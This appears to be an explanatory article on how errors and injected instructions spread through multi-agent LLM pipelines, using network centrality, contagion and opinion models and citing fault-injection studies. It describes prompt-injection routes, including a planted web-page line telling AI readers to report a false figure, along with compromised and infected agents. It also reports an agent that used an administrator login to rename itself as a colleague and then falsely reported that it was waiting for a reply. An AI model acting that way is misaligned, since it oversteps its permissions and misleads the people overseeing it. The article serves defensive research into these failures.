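# How an agent's position in an LLM pipeline affects the spread of errors and injected instructions

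## What is an agent pipeline, and how does an error spread through one?

An agent pipeline is a system in which several AI agents pass text to one another to produce one result. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and returns text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the harness. The harness assembles the text that the model reads (its context), runs the tools that the model calls, such as a web search, and keeps track of the task. Developers build pipelines because they expect dividing the work among agents to make it more reliable, an assumption that *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) questions.

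A message between agents is ordinary text. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's prompt in each round as its original prompt plus the latest messages from the agents connected to it. A false sentence therefore arrives in the same form as a true one. Such a sentence spoils one answer in a single-agent system, but according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the receiving agent in a pipeline may accept it as valid input, and the error can then spread undetected from agent to agent, often with wider consequences at each step.

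### Six agents and one wrong figure

Suppose a town asks such a system whether a certain electric bus can serve its routes without charging during the day. A planner divides up the question. Three researcher agents look up the length of the routes, the range of the bus and the price of chargers. A writer combines their notes into a briefing, and a reviewer checks the briefing before the town receives it. The longest route is 300 kilometres a day and the manufacturer gives a range of 240 kilometres, so the town needs daytime chargers. But the agent researching the range swaps two digits and reports 420 kilometres.

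If the writer sees only the researchers' notes, it has nothing to compare the figure with. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a four-stage pipeline for mathematics problems in which each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. They planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer at the first stage. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy. It kept 69% when the three later stages also saw the original problem, which is known as re-grounding.

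Having its own evidence does not fully protect the receiving agent either. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff. One agent sent a draft answer to a second agent, which also had the relevant passages or database description and gave the final answer. In 2,667 cases the second agent answered correctly when it saw no message. Seeing the message made 297 of these answers (11%) wrong, and the share reached 32% in the worst of 25 combinations of model and task. Gong and colleagues audited 82 of the overturned answers, and 77 matched the wrong answer in the message. On question-answering tasks, relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference. Ignoring all messages would be a poor remedy, though, because removing the message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points in cases where the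 first agent was right.

Longer runs show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues examined the records of 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. An LLM annotated the records, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### The communication graph

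A communication graph shows which agents receive each agent's output. Each agent is a node, and an arrow (a directed edge) runs from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second agent's context. In the bus pipeline, arrows run from the planner to the three researchers, from each researcher to the writer, and from the writer to the reviewer. The range researcher is upstream of the writer and the reviewer, and they are downstream of it. The wrong figure cannot reach the route researcher because no path leads there from the range researcher.

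A developer could connect the same six agents in other ways. The shape of the graph is called its topology, and four shapes appear often in the literature.

| Topology | The six agents | Where the wrong range can go |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Planner → route researcher → range researcher → price researcher → writer → reviewer | To the price researcher, then the writer, then the reviewer |
| Star | The other five agents exchange messages only with the planner | To the planner, and through it to the other four |
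| Tree | The planner exchanges messages with the writer and the reviewer; the writer exchanges messages with the three researchers | To the writer, then to the planner and the other researchers, and last to the reviewer |
| Fully connected | Every agent reads every other agent | To all five others in one step |

The planner in the star is a hub, the agent that most messages pass through. A worker is an agent at the edge of a star or tree that exchanges messages only with its hub.

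Studies often name a software framework instead of a topology. Xie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues agree that MetaGPT, which organises agents like the staff of a software company, is a chain, but they classify AutoGen and CAMEL differently. Xie and colleagues class both as meshes (densely connected graphs), while Yang and colleagues class AutoGen as a tree and CAMEL as a star. Yang and colleagues also give GPTSwarm as their fully connected example. Xie and colleagues class LangChain as a chain and CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, yet *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a strict three-agent chain built in LangGraph. These frameworks are toolkits, and a developer can usually build more than one topology with them, so a reader can infer little about the topology from the framework's name alone.

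Even "chain" has several meanings. In Bu and colleagues' pipeline, each stage reads only the previous stage's output. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent sees the answers of all the agents before it, so a chain of six agents has 15 arrows instead of 5. *Topology Matters* (2025), an experiment on leaks of private data between agents, includes a chain in which messages travel both ways. There the wrong range could travel back to the planner, so "upstream" has little meaning.

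### Position, role and privilege

An agent's position is its place in the communication graph, its role is what the prompt asks it to do, and its privilege is the set of tools and actions it may use. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a base model, a role, a memory and a set of tools, none of which determines which other agents read its output. The bus reviewer has the same role in all four topologies, but it is the last agent in the chain and a worker in the star. Permission to publish the briefing on the town's website would raise its privilege without changing its position or role.

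In practice, an agent's position, role and tools tend to go together. A hub is usually also the agent prompted to direct the others, and it may have tools that they lack. An experiment that compares a faulty supervisor with a faulty worker therefore changes at least position and role together, and either could cause the difference in harm.

An agent's permissions can let it do damage regardless of who reads its messages. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Because the agent had an administrator's login to the company chat, it was able to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

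### Kinds of fault

The simplest possible origin of the figure of 420 is an ordinary mistake. The range researcher misreads a page, with no attacker involved, and might well read it correctly on a second run. The figure could also come from a faulty agent, which makes mistakes persistently because of, say, a bad instruction or a weak model. Or it could come from a compromised agent, which an attacker controls, for instance through its instructions or memory.

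In an injection, by contrast, an attacker plants text where an agent that is working correctly will read it. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI system to report a range of 420 kilometres. The agent treats the planted text as an instruction or as a trusted fact. Zhou and colleagues list prompts, memory and tools as routes for attacks. They distinguish attacker-controlled agents from "infected" agents, which the attacker did not tamper with but which read the attacker's claim and pass it on. In their experiments, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when a defence dealt only with attacker-controlled agents than when it also dealt with infected ones.

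Researchers study ordinary mistakes by planting them, a practice called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system, and that a planted fault is repeatable. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted faults in two ways, by rewriting an agent's profile and by inserting errors into its messages.

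A planted mistake may have more influence than a natural one. To measure how incidental errors spread, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's system-level instructions. Models generally give such instructions more weight than other text, and a natural error such as a misread digit doesn't get that extra weight. The spread of an error planted this way is arguably closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

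A fault in the input that agents share has no position in the pipeline. If the town's request had contained the wrong range, every agent that read the request would have started from that error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors in the shared input with errors in one agent's input across six kinds of workflow. Shared errors lowered mean accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by roughly 2 to 4.

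### When has an agent adopted an error?

An agent adopts an error when its output states the false claim or relies on it. Xie and colleagues count an output as stating the claim if it says or logically implies it, and as relying on the claim if the output's conclusion or action would no longer hold once the claim was removed from the agent's context or negated. Suppose the writer's draft reads "each bus can run all day on one charge". That sentence depends on the number 420 but doesn't contain it, so a search of the messages for "420" would miss the adoption.

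*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, defines in more detail what counts as adopting an error. Using a value derived from the false one counts, so a writer that promises 120 kilometres to spare on the longest route has adopted the error. A reviewer that searches the web for "bus range 420 km" has not, because it uses the disputed value only to verify it.

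Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count an agent as having adopted an error when it only mentioned it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, tested three agents that planned a trip, one of which had the wrong destination in its instructions. An LLM judge flagged every statement that contradicted the facts. When all three agents could read one another's outputs, the error rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues first took this for contamination. Three other judge models then relabelled the saved outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. For asserted values alone, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the 50 outputs by teammates that had seen the wrong destination, 49 reported it as another source's claim. The evidence is limited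 because the study covered one system, ran ten trials with full sharing, had no human check of the labels, and used prompts that asked agents to flag discrepancies. Still, it shows that a scoring rule can produce most of an apparent cascade.

### Coverage and final-output failure

Once adoption has a definition, studies measure one of two outcomes, and sometimes both. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted a given error. Xie and colleagues write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted it by round t, and define coverage among n agents as the average:

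S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n

If the range researcher, the writer and the reviewer have all adopted the figure of 420, coverage is three agents out of six, or 50%. Final-output failure depends only on what the whole system returns, here whether it tells the town that daytime chargers are unnecessary.

Coverage does not determine whether the final answer is right. In the fully connected version, five agents might repeat the wrong range until the reviewer opens the manufacturer's data sheet and corrects the briefing. The town then gets the right answer despite 83% coverage. In the chain, the first five agents might all have the range right and the reviewer might introduce the wrong figure, 420, in its last edit. The town then gets the wrong answer even though coverage is only 17%.

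A pipeline can return a wrong answer even if no agent adopts an error. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) describes a mathematics task on which the agents' first answer and last recorded answer were both 12, which was correct, but the system returned 10. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

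*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a chain of planner, executor, specialist and validator, with false or manipulative content planted at the planner and 100 runs per condition. Without checks, at least one agent showed the contamination in 78 runs, the final output did in 75, and all four agents did in 39. With a check against a trusted record at every handoff, at least one agent still showed the contamination in 60 runs, but it never appeared in the final output or in all four agents. Counting contaminated outputs can understate how many agents the content passed through. In the unchecked runs, the planner's output showed the contamination only 40 times, so in at least 35 runs the final output was contaminated although the planner's looked clean.

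The choice of outcome to measure can reverse a ranking of positions. In the six-agent chain, an error that starts at the planner can reach all six agents, while one that starts at the reviewer can reach only the reviewer. Ranked by coverage, the planner's position is more dangerous. But five agents can correct the planner's error before the town reads the briefing, and none can correct the reviewer's, so a ranking by final outputs could put the reviewer first from the same runs. Measuring only whether the final answer is correct also leaves out how errors spread, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, quite different patterns of adoption and correction can produce the same result.

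## What do network models predict about the most dangerous position?

Network researchers score a node's position with a centrality, a number that depends only on the shape of the graph. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) lists more than 300 of them. They often rank the same nodes differently because they define importance differently, such as by how many neighbours a node has, how many paths it lies on, or how important its neighbours are. Models of contagion and opinion change predict how far a fault will spread from each position, using assumptions about how errors move from one agent to the next that most centralities lack.

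### Scoring the positions in one pipeline

Each of the usual measures scores every agent in the bus pipeline, which runs from the planner through the three researchers to the writer and then the reviewer.

Degree is the number of arrows at a node. The writer has the highest degree, four, with three arrows coming in and one going out. Out-degree counts only outgoing arrows, and the planner has the most, with three. Downstream reach is the number of agents a node's output can reach, directly or through other agents. It is five for the planner and zero for the reviewer.

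An agent's betweenness is the share of shortest paths from one agent to another that pass through it, added up over every pair of other agents. The writer scores 4 because all paths to the reviewer from the planner and the three researchers pass through it. Each researcher scores 0.67 because it is on one of the three shortest paths from the planner to the writer and one of the three from the planner to the reviewer.

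Closeness measures how near an agent is to those it can reach. One version divides 1 by the distance to each of those agents and adds the results, so the planner scores 3 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 3.83. Another common version divides 1 by the average distance to the agents within reach. It would rank the writer first, because the only agent the writer can reach is one step away.

Eigenvector centrality also takes the neighbours' scores into account. As *Rank the spreading influence of nodes using dynamic Markov process* (2022) defines it, node i has the score

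vᵢ = (1/λ) × (the sum of vⱼ over its neighbours j).

A set of scores that satisfies this equation for every node is an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix A, the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes are linked. λ is the matching eigenvalue. The largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is the spectral radius, ρ(A), which is roughly the factor by which the number of walks through the graph grows with each extra step. No walk in the bus pipeline has more than three steps, so every eigenvalue is zero. *A local eigenvector centrality* (2025) finds the same for any one-way path and concludes that eigenvector analysis is impossible there. More generally, according to *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024), a node in a directed graph has a score above zero only if it belongs to a group whose members can all reach one another, or lies downstream of such a group.

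Katz centrality avoids these zeros by adding 1 to every score. *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) defines it as a weighted sum of all walks that start at a node, in which a walk of length ℓ counts α^ℓ for some α between 0 and 1. The sum is finite if α is smaller than 1/ρ(A), or for any α if the graph has no loops. With α = 0.5, the planner has three walks each of length one, two and three, so it scores 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 3.63.

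PageRank, which Google's search engine made famous, is a variant of Katz centrality. *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality* (2017) explains that PageRank differs in having each node divide a limited amount evenly among its neighbours. In its usual form, PageRank follows incoming arrows, so it scores what arrives at a node. With the standard factor of 0.85, the reviewer's score is 1 + 0.85 × 4.27 = 4.63, where 4.27 is the writer's score.

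| Measure | Planner | Each researcher | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 2 | **4** | 1 |
| Out-degree | **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Downstream reach | **5** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0.67 | **4** | 0 |
| Closeness (sum of 1/distance) | **3.83** | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Katz (α = 0.5) | **3.63** | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| PageRank (factor 0.85) | 1 | 1.28 | 4.27 | **4.63** |

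Three agents each rank first on at least one measure. The planner ranks first on the measures that follow an agent's output downstream. The writer ranks first on betweenness because other agents' errors have to pass through it, but betweenness is a poor guide to the effect of the writer's own errors. The reviewer ranks first on PageRank because PageRank measures exposure.

The ranking also depends on the damping factor and the direction of the arrows. With a damping factor of 0.5, PageRank would put the writer ahead of the reviewer. With all the arrows reversed, PageRank measures spreading power instead of exposure, and the planner scores 4.89, the writer 1.85, each researcher 1.52 and the reviewer 1. The writer ranks above the researchers because the reviewer reads only the writer's output, while the writer reads three sets of notes and so its score is split among the three researchers.

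### A contagion model

Choosing among these scores requires a model of how an error spreads. Xie and colleagues model the error as an infection. As before, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. The adoption rate β is the probability that a message from an agent with the error makes the agent that reads it adopt the error. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent with the error drops it in the next round, through self-correction, outside checking or forgetting.

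Suppose agent i reads agent j. The message passes on the error only if j has it (probability sⱼ) and the message persuades i (probability β), so it fails to do so with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If the messages act independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t)),

where j runs over all the agents that i reads. Agent i has the error in the next round if it already had the error and kept it, or if it was free of the error and caught it:

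sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

With β = 0.5, the writer accepts a wrong figure from one researcher half the time. If all three researchers repeat the figure, the writer accepts it with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, even if two of them copied it from the third.

Xie and colleagues also tried a formula that adds the exposures together, 1 − exp(−β × the sum of sⱼ). This formula caps the probability that a single message persuades its reader at 63%, and it fitted their one-way chain much worse.

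The model yields a condition for early growth. While few agents have the error, every sⱼ is small and products of two or more of them are negligible. Then fᵢ is close to β times the sum of sⱼ, and 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. If aᵢⱼ = 1 when agent i reads agent j, the update becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where s(t) is the list of all agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. After many rounds, each further multiplication scales the list by roughly the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets, (1 − δ) + βρ(A). The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means

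βρ(A) > δ.

For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 in the fully connected graph, 2 in a star with two-way links and 0 in a one-way chain. If an agent drops the error with probability 0.4 in each round, the error grows in the fully connected graph once β is above 0.1, and in the star once it is above 0.2. In the chain, no value of β is high enough.

Xie and colleagues use the same mathematics to identify the worst starting position. Early growth mainly follows the principal eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, so they pick the agent with the largest entry in that vector. In the five-agent star, the hub's entry is twice a worker's, and the hub was the more harmful starting point in the two star systems they tested.

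### The growth condition fails in a one-way chain

Xie and colleagues' own calibration contradicts the condition. They ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each topology. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Their appendix shows that the graph they call "layered" was a one-way chain, so ρ(A) was zero. The best-fitting rates for it were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. The condition is then 0 > 0.005, which is false, so it predicts no growth. But the codeword reached a final coverage of 92%.

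A second layered graph added backward links to the chain, each with probability 0.3. A single backward link between neighbours creates a loop and raises ρ(A) to 1. If the draw produced at least one such link, the condition predicts growth, since its left side (0.85) far exceeds its right side (0.02). Yet final coverage was 82%, lower than in the plain chain.

The eigenvalue shortcut causes this problem. The full update rule works well for a chain. With the fitted rates, it gives a coverage of 38% after one round and 93% after four if the error starts at the first agent. If the error starts at the last agent, coverage never rises above the initial 20%. The eigenvalue describes what happens after very many rounds, when every agent in a chain has dropped the error and no loop brings it back. A pipeline usually returns its result long before then.

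Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar condition from a richer model, in which agents can reject a claim before passing it on and can remember a correction for a while. As is usual, they require the network to be irreducible, meaning that every agent can reach every other, and no one-way pipeline meets this requirement.

The calibration also cannot show that the model gets the effect of the starting position right, because Xie and colleagues started every simulated agent at the same level of infection, the average after the first round. They chose two rates to match only four points on each curve. One of these rates, β, was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads at most one other, and 0.37 in the fully connected graph, where each reads four, so a rate measured in one topology may not hold in another. One possible explanation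 for the difference is that an agent gives each message less weight when it reads more of them. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Adding up paths instead

A sum over paths doesn't require loops. *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (2026) interprets Katz centrality as an agent's total direct and indirect influence. A path sum with α = β approximates the contagion model's prediction for a single pass through a pipeline.

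Suppose the planner in the bus pipeline makes an error, β is 0.5 and no agent recovers. Each researcher adopts the error with a probability of 0.5. The chance that a given researcher adopts the error and passes it to the writer is 0.25, so the writer adopts it with a probability of 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, and the reviewer with a probability of 0.29. On average, 2.37 more agents adopt the error. The Katz score without the added 1 is 2.63, which is slightly too high because it adds up the three routes to the writer, although the writer can adopt the error only once.

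| Where the error starts | Expected further adoptions | Probability that the reviewer ends up with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| One researcher | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Writer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the risk of final-output failure. As in the six-agent chain, the planner is the most dangerous position by coverage and the reviewer by final output. The risk depends on the number of routes to the output as well as the distance. The planner is one step further from the reviewer than the researchers are, but its errors are slightly more likely than theirs to reach the reviewer because they travel by three routes.

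Another path sum, from *Locating influential nodes via dynamics-sensitive centrality* (2015), includes recovery and stops after a set number of rounds, so it suits a pipeline that always runs for a known time. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies a path sum to LLM communication graphs, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The paper uses the spectral radius to tell graphs with loops from graphs without them, and treats it as only a first, cautious prediction of how errors will grow.

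### Power to spread and exposure

Eigenvectors are usable when the graph has loops, but a directed graph has two principal eigenvectors, left and right. In Xie and colleagues' matrix, aᵢⱼ = 1 means that agent i reads agent j. The right eigenvector of this matrix shows which agents end up most infected, and the left eigenvector shows how much an infection starting at each agent contributes to later growth. *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics* (2010) calls an agent's entry in the left eigenvector its dynamical influence and explains it as the agent's ability to start many arbitrarily long walks through the graph.

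Suppose three agents from the bus pipeline are connected so that the writer and the range researcher read each other, the reviewer reads the writer, and nobody reads the reviewer. The right eigenvector gives all three the same score, because the error can reach all of them. The left eigenvector gives the writer and the researcher 1 each and the reviewer 0. A developer who used the right eigenvector to find the worst starting position would rank the reviewer equal to the other two, although an error that starts there can't spread to any other agent.

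Xie and colleagues refer only to "the principal eigenvector". This is unambiguous in a two-way star or a fully connected graph, where every link runs in both directions and the left and right eigenvectors coincide. In undirected networks, as *Locating influential nodes* points out, a node with more influence is also more likely to catch the infection. In directed networks, according to *Influence and Influenceability* (2022), the nodes that can reach the most others may differ from the nodes that the most others can reach. That paper uses the labels "left" and "right" the other way round, so anyone who computes these scores needs to check which direction the matrix entries represent.

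### An opinion model

In the contagion model an agent either has the error or doesn't, and a correct neighbour has no power to pull it back. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups, lets every neighbour pull. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to LLM agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Agent i has a belief bᵢ(t), for example the probability that it gives to a false answer, and a prior belief pᵢ that it formed before the discussion. In each round it updates as follows:

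bᵢ(t+1) = γpᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ(t) + (1 − α) × (the sum of wᵢⱼbⱼ(t) over its neighbours j)].

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, its attachment to the prior belief, and α (unrelated to the α in Katz centrality) is the weight it gives to its own latest belief. The attention weight wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that it gives to each neighbour, and these shares add up to 1.

When the discussion has settled, bᵢ(t+1) equals bᵢ(t). Collecting the bᵢ terms on one side and dividing gives

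bᵢ = (1 − ψ)pᵢ + ψ × (the sum of wᵢⱼbⱼ), with ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

The peer pull, ψ, is the weight of the neighbours' beliefs relative to the agent's own prior. For example, an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75 has a peer pull of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Now suppose one of N agents is an attacker that always gives the false answer a probability of 1, while all the other agents start at 0. The average final belief is then the attacker's share of the group's opinion. Let w be the attention weight that a reader gives to the attacker when it also reads other agents.

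If the attacker is the hub of a star, each worker reads only the attacker and settles at a belief of ψ. The attacker's share is

r(hub) = (1 + (N − 1)ψ) / N.

In a fully connected graph each honest agent reads the attacker with weight w and the other honest agents, who hold the same belief b as it does, with weight 1 − w. So b = ψ(w + (1 − w)b), which gives b = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)), and

r(fully connected) = (1 + (N − 1)b) / N.

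If the attacker is a worker, its opinion has to pass through an honest hub. The hub's belief is h = ψ(w + (1 − w)l), where l is the belief of the other workers. They read only the hub, so l = ψh. Substituting gives h = ψw / (1 − ψ²(1 − w)), and

r(worker) = (1 + h + (N − 2)ψh) / N.

The results below are for six agents with a peer pull of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.2, which makes readers with five sources treat them equally.

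| Attacker's position | Attacker's share | Average belief of the five honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | (1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected graph | (1 + 5 × 0.167) / 6 = 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Worker in a star | (1 + 0.125 + 4 × 0.0625) / 6 = 0.23 | 0.075 |

The share includes the attacker's own opinion, which contributes 0.17 in every row and makes the positions look more alike than they are. The last column excludes that contribution. In that column, the hub attacker moves the honest agents three times as far as an attacker in the fully connected graph does, and nearly seven times as far as an attacking worker does. Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any group of three or more agents, as long as the peer pull and the attention weight are strictly between 0 and 1.

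The difference is even larger if the hub writes the final answer, as supervisors often do. An attacker at the hub controls the answer completely, while one at a worker moves the hub's belief only to 0.125.

Much of the pattern comes from competition for attention. The hub attacker's share doesn't depend on w, because the workers read only the hub, but the other attackers have to compete. To hold more than half of the six-agent group's opinion at a peer pull of 0.5, an attacker in the fully connected graph would need more than two thirds of each reader's attention. An attacker in a worker position would fall short even with the hub's full attention.

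#### Larger groups

As the group grows, the hub attacker's share approaches the peer pull ψ. The other two shares shrink towards zero if every agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours. With 50 agents and a peer pull of 0.5, the hub attacker's share is 0.51 and the other two are 0.04 and 0.03.

The assumption of equal attention may be too optimistic, because a persuasive attacker could hold a fixed part of its readers' attention however many other agents they read. If that part stays at 0.2, the share in the fully connected graph tends to 0.17 and the worker's share to 0.06. Adding honest agents therefore reduces an attacker's share only to a limit, which depends on how persuasive the attacker is.

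#### Where the prediction depends on the assumptions

The hub's advantage depends entirely on the honest agents' attachment to their prior beliefs. If that attachment, γ, is zero, the peer pull is 1 and all three formulas give the attacker a share of 1. A single agent that never yields then eventually persuades everyone connected to it, and its position affects only how long that takes. A developer whose agents readily give way to their peers would therefore gain little in the long run from keeping an attacker away from the hub, although a short discussion might end before the attacker has persuaded everyone.

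Abedini and colleagues analyse stars and fully connected graphs, but the settled-belief equation also works for a one-way chain, where it is again a sum over paths. With six agents and a peer pull of 0.5, each agent adopts half of the previous agent's belief. An attacker at the start of the chain has a 0.33 share of the average belief but moves the last agent's belief only to 0.03. An attacker at the end has a share of 0.17 but fully controls the output. The opinion model's ranking of the two positions, like the contagion model's, reverses when the outcome changes from average belief to final output.

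Real discussions between LLM agents follow the model fairly closely. Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents with six language models on 100 commonsense questions and 100 tool-choice questions. The agents reported their beliefs as probabilities over ten rounds, and the researchers fitted the model's equations to those reports. The fitted model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the dataset. When the researchers fitted it only to the reports up to round 7, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

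The second test is less demanding than it sounds, because beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also do well. A better test is whether the theory can rank positions by attacker success without any fitting. In the six-agent runs, the hub attacker was the most successful and the worker attacker the least, as the theory predicted.

### Is one wrong neighbour enough, or does it take a majority?

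The danger of a position also depends on how agents combine conflicting messages. The contagion model above is a simple contagion, in which a single wrong neighbour can infect an agent and each additional one adds another chance of infection. In threshold contagion, an agent adopts an error only when enough of its sources, such as a majority, agree on it. Extra links therefore help errors spread under simple contagion but can hinder them under threshold contagion, because an agent with more correct sources needs more wrong ones to form a majority.

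Suppose each agent independently starts out wrong with probability 0.2. Under the simple rule, each wrong neighbour has a 0.5 probability of persuading an agent that is right, and nobody corrects an agent that is wrong. After one exchange, an agent with d neighbours is wrong with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9^d. Under the majority rule, an agent adopts the most common answer among its own and its neighbours' answers. Niu and colleagues use this rule as a benchmark for how communication helps when no attacker is present.

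| Neighbours | Wrong under the simple rule | Wrong under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 6% |
| 6 | 57% | 3% |

Extra links do harm under simple contagion because each one gives errors another route to an agent, but they help under the majority rule because most of the additional answers are right. Under the majority rule, the hub of a star is dangerous because each worker has only its own answer to weigh against the hub's, so a faulty hub produces a tie. If a worker could also read the answers of two correct colleagues, the hub would be outvoted three to one.

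The majority rule protects agents only when most of them are right and their mistakes are independent. If every agent starts with a 60% chance of being wrong, voting with six neighbours raises that chance to 71%. Agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty input are likely to make the same mistakes, so the number of independent opinions grows more slowly than the number of links.

Niu and colleagues show that, even under simple contagion, the effect of extra links depends on whether each link keeps its strength. If it does, their growth factor is proportional to ρ(A), so it is 2.5 times as high in a fully connected group of six as in a ring of six, where each agent has two neighbours. If each sender instead divides a fixed total influence among its readers, and every agent has at least one reader, the factor is the same for all topologies. Groups of limited size can still differ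 in risk when the factor is the same. In one series of simulations with 32 agents and a fixed total influence per sender, the factor was 1.2 at every density, but the probability of a large outbreak ranged from 16% to 28%.

They also tested extra links with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. Each copy had a correct private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and one copy sent out a false report with a stated reliability of 0.80. The average number of neighbours that adopted the false report directly from the first sender rose from 0.67 in the ring to 1.67 in the fully connected graph. One third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in both graphs, so the increase came entirely from exposing more of them. This result resembles simple contagion, but the design made it likely because the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, and two of the six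 private sources had a lower stated reliability than the false report. The test confirms that exposing more neighbours produces more adoptions when the adoption rate stays the same, but it doesn't show how agents weigh conflicting messages that have no stated reliability.

Other evidence suggests that LLM agents follow neither rule exactly. An error doesn't always need a majority to spread, since single messages overturned some correct answers in Gong and colleagues' handoffs. But a fixed chance of infection per message doesn't explain Xie and colleagues' results either, because the adoption rate they fitted per message was much lower where agents read four others than where they read one.

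## Does a faulty hub do more harm than a faulty worker?

In both the contagion model and the opinion model, the hub of a two-way star ranks above its workers. Experiments can test this ranking by planting the same fault in the hub in some runs and in a worker in others.

### The same false notice at a supervisor and at a worker

Xie and colleagues ran this comparison in two star systems, one built with CrewAI and one with LangGraph. Each had a supervisor and three workers, who were a researcher, a developer and a reviewer in CrewAI, and a planner, a coder and a reviewer in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues again used the outdated notice about a data source as the error, and put it at the start of one agent's system-level instructions. They counted an agent as infected if it carried the notice forward, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

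| System | Infection rate, notice at the supervisor | Infection rate, notice at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

Other positions also reached the supervisor's 100%. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice at the first agent of MetaGPT's chain, it infected all four agents in every run, and the two densely connected systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, also ended at 100%. By this measure, the hub of a star was no more dangerous than the first agent of a chain, and the workers were unusual in doing so little harm.

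### The contagion model predicts a much smaller gap

In a two-way star, the ratio of the hub's eigenvector centrality to a worker's is the square root of the number of workers. With three workers, this ratio is 1.7, far below the measured ratios of 6.3 and 10.3.

Eigenvector centrality describes only early growth, so the full contagion model gives a fairer comparison. Xie and colleagues fitted an adoption rate of 0.67 and a recovery rate of zero for a five-agent star. With these rates, the model predicts the following coverage in a star of four.

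| Round | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% |

The worker's error spreads one step later than the hub's because it has to reach the hub first, but its coverage soon catches up. A higher adoption rate would not produce a large lasting gap either. If agents adopted the error from every message that carried it, coverage after the first round would be 100% for the hub's error and 50% for the worker's, and the two would be equal after the second.

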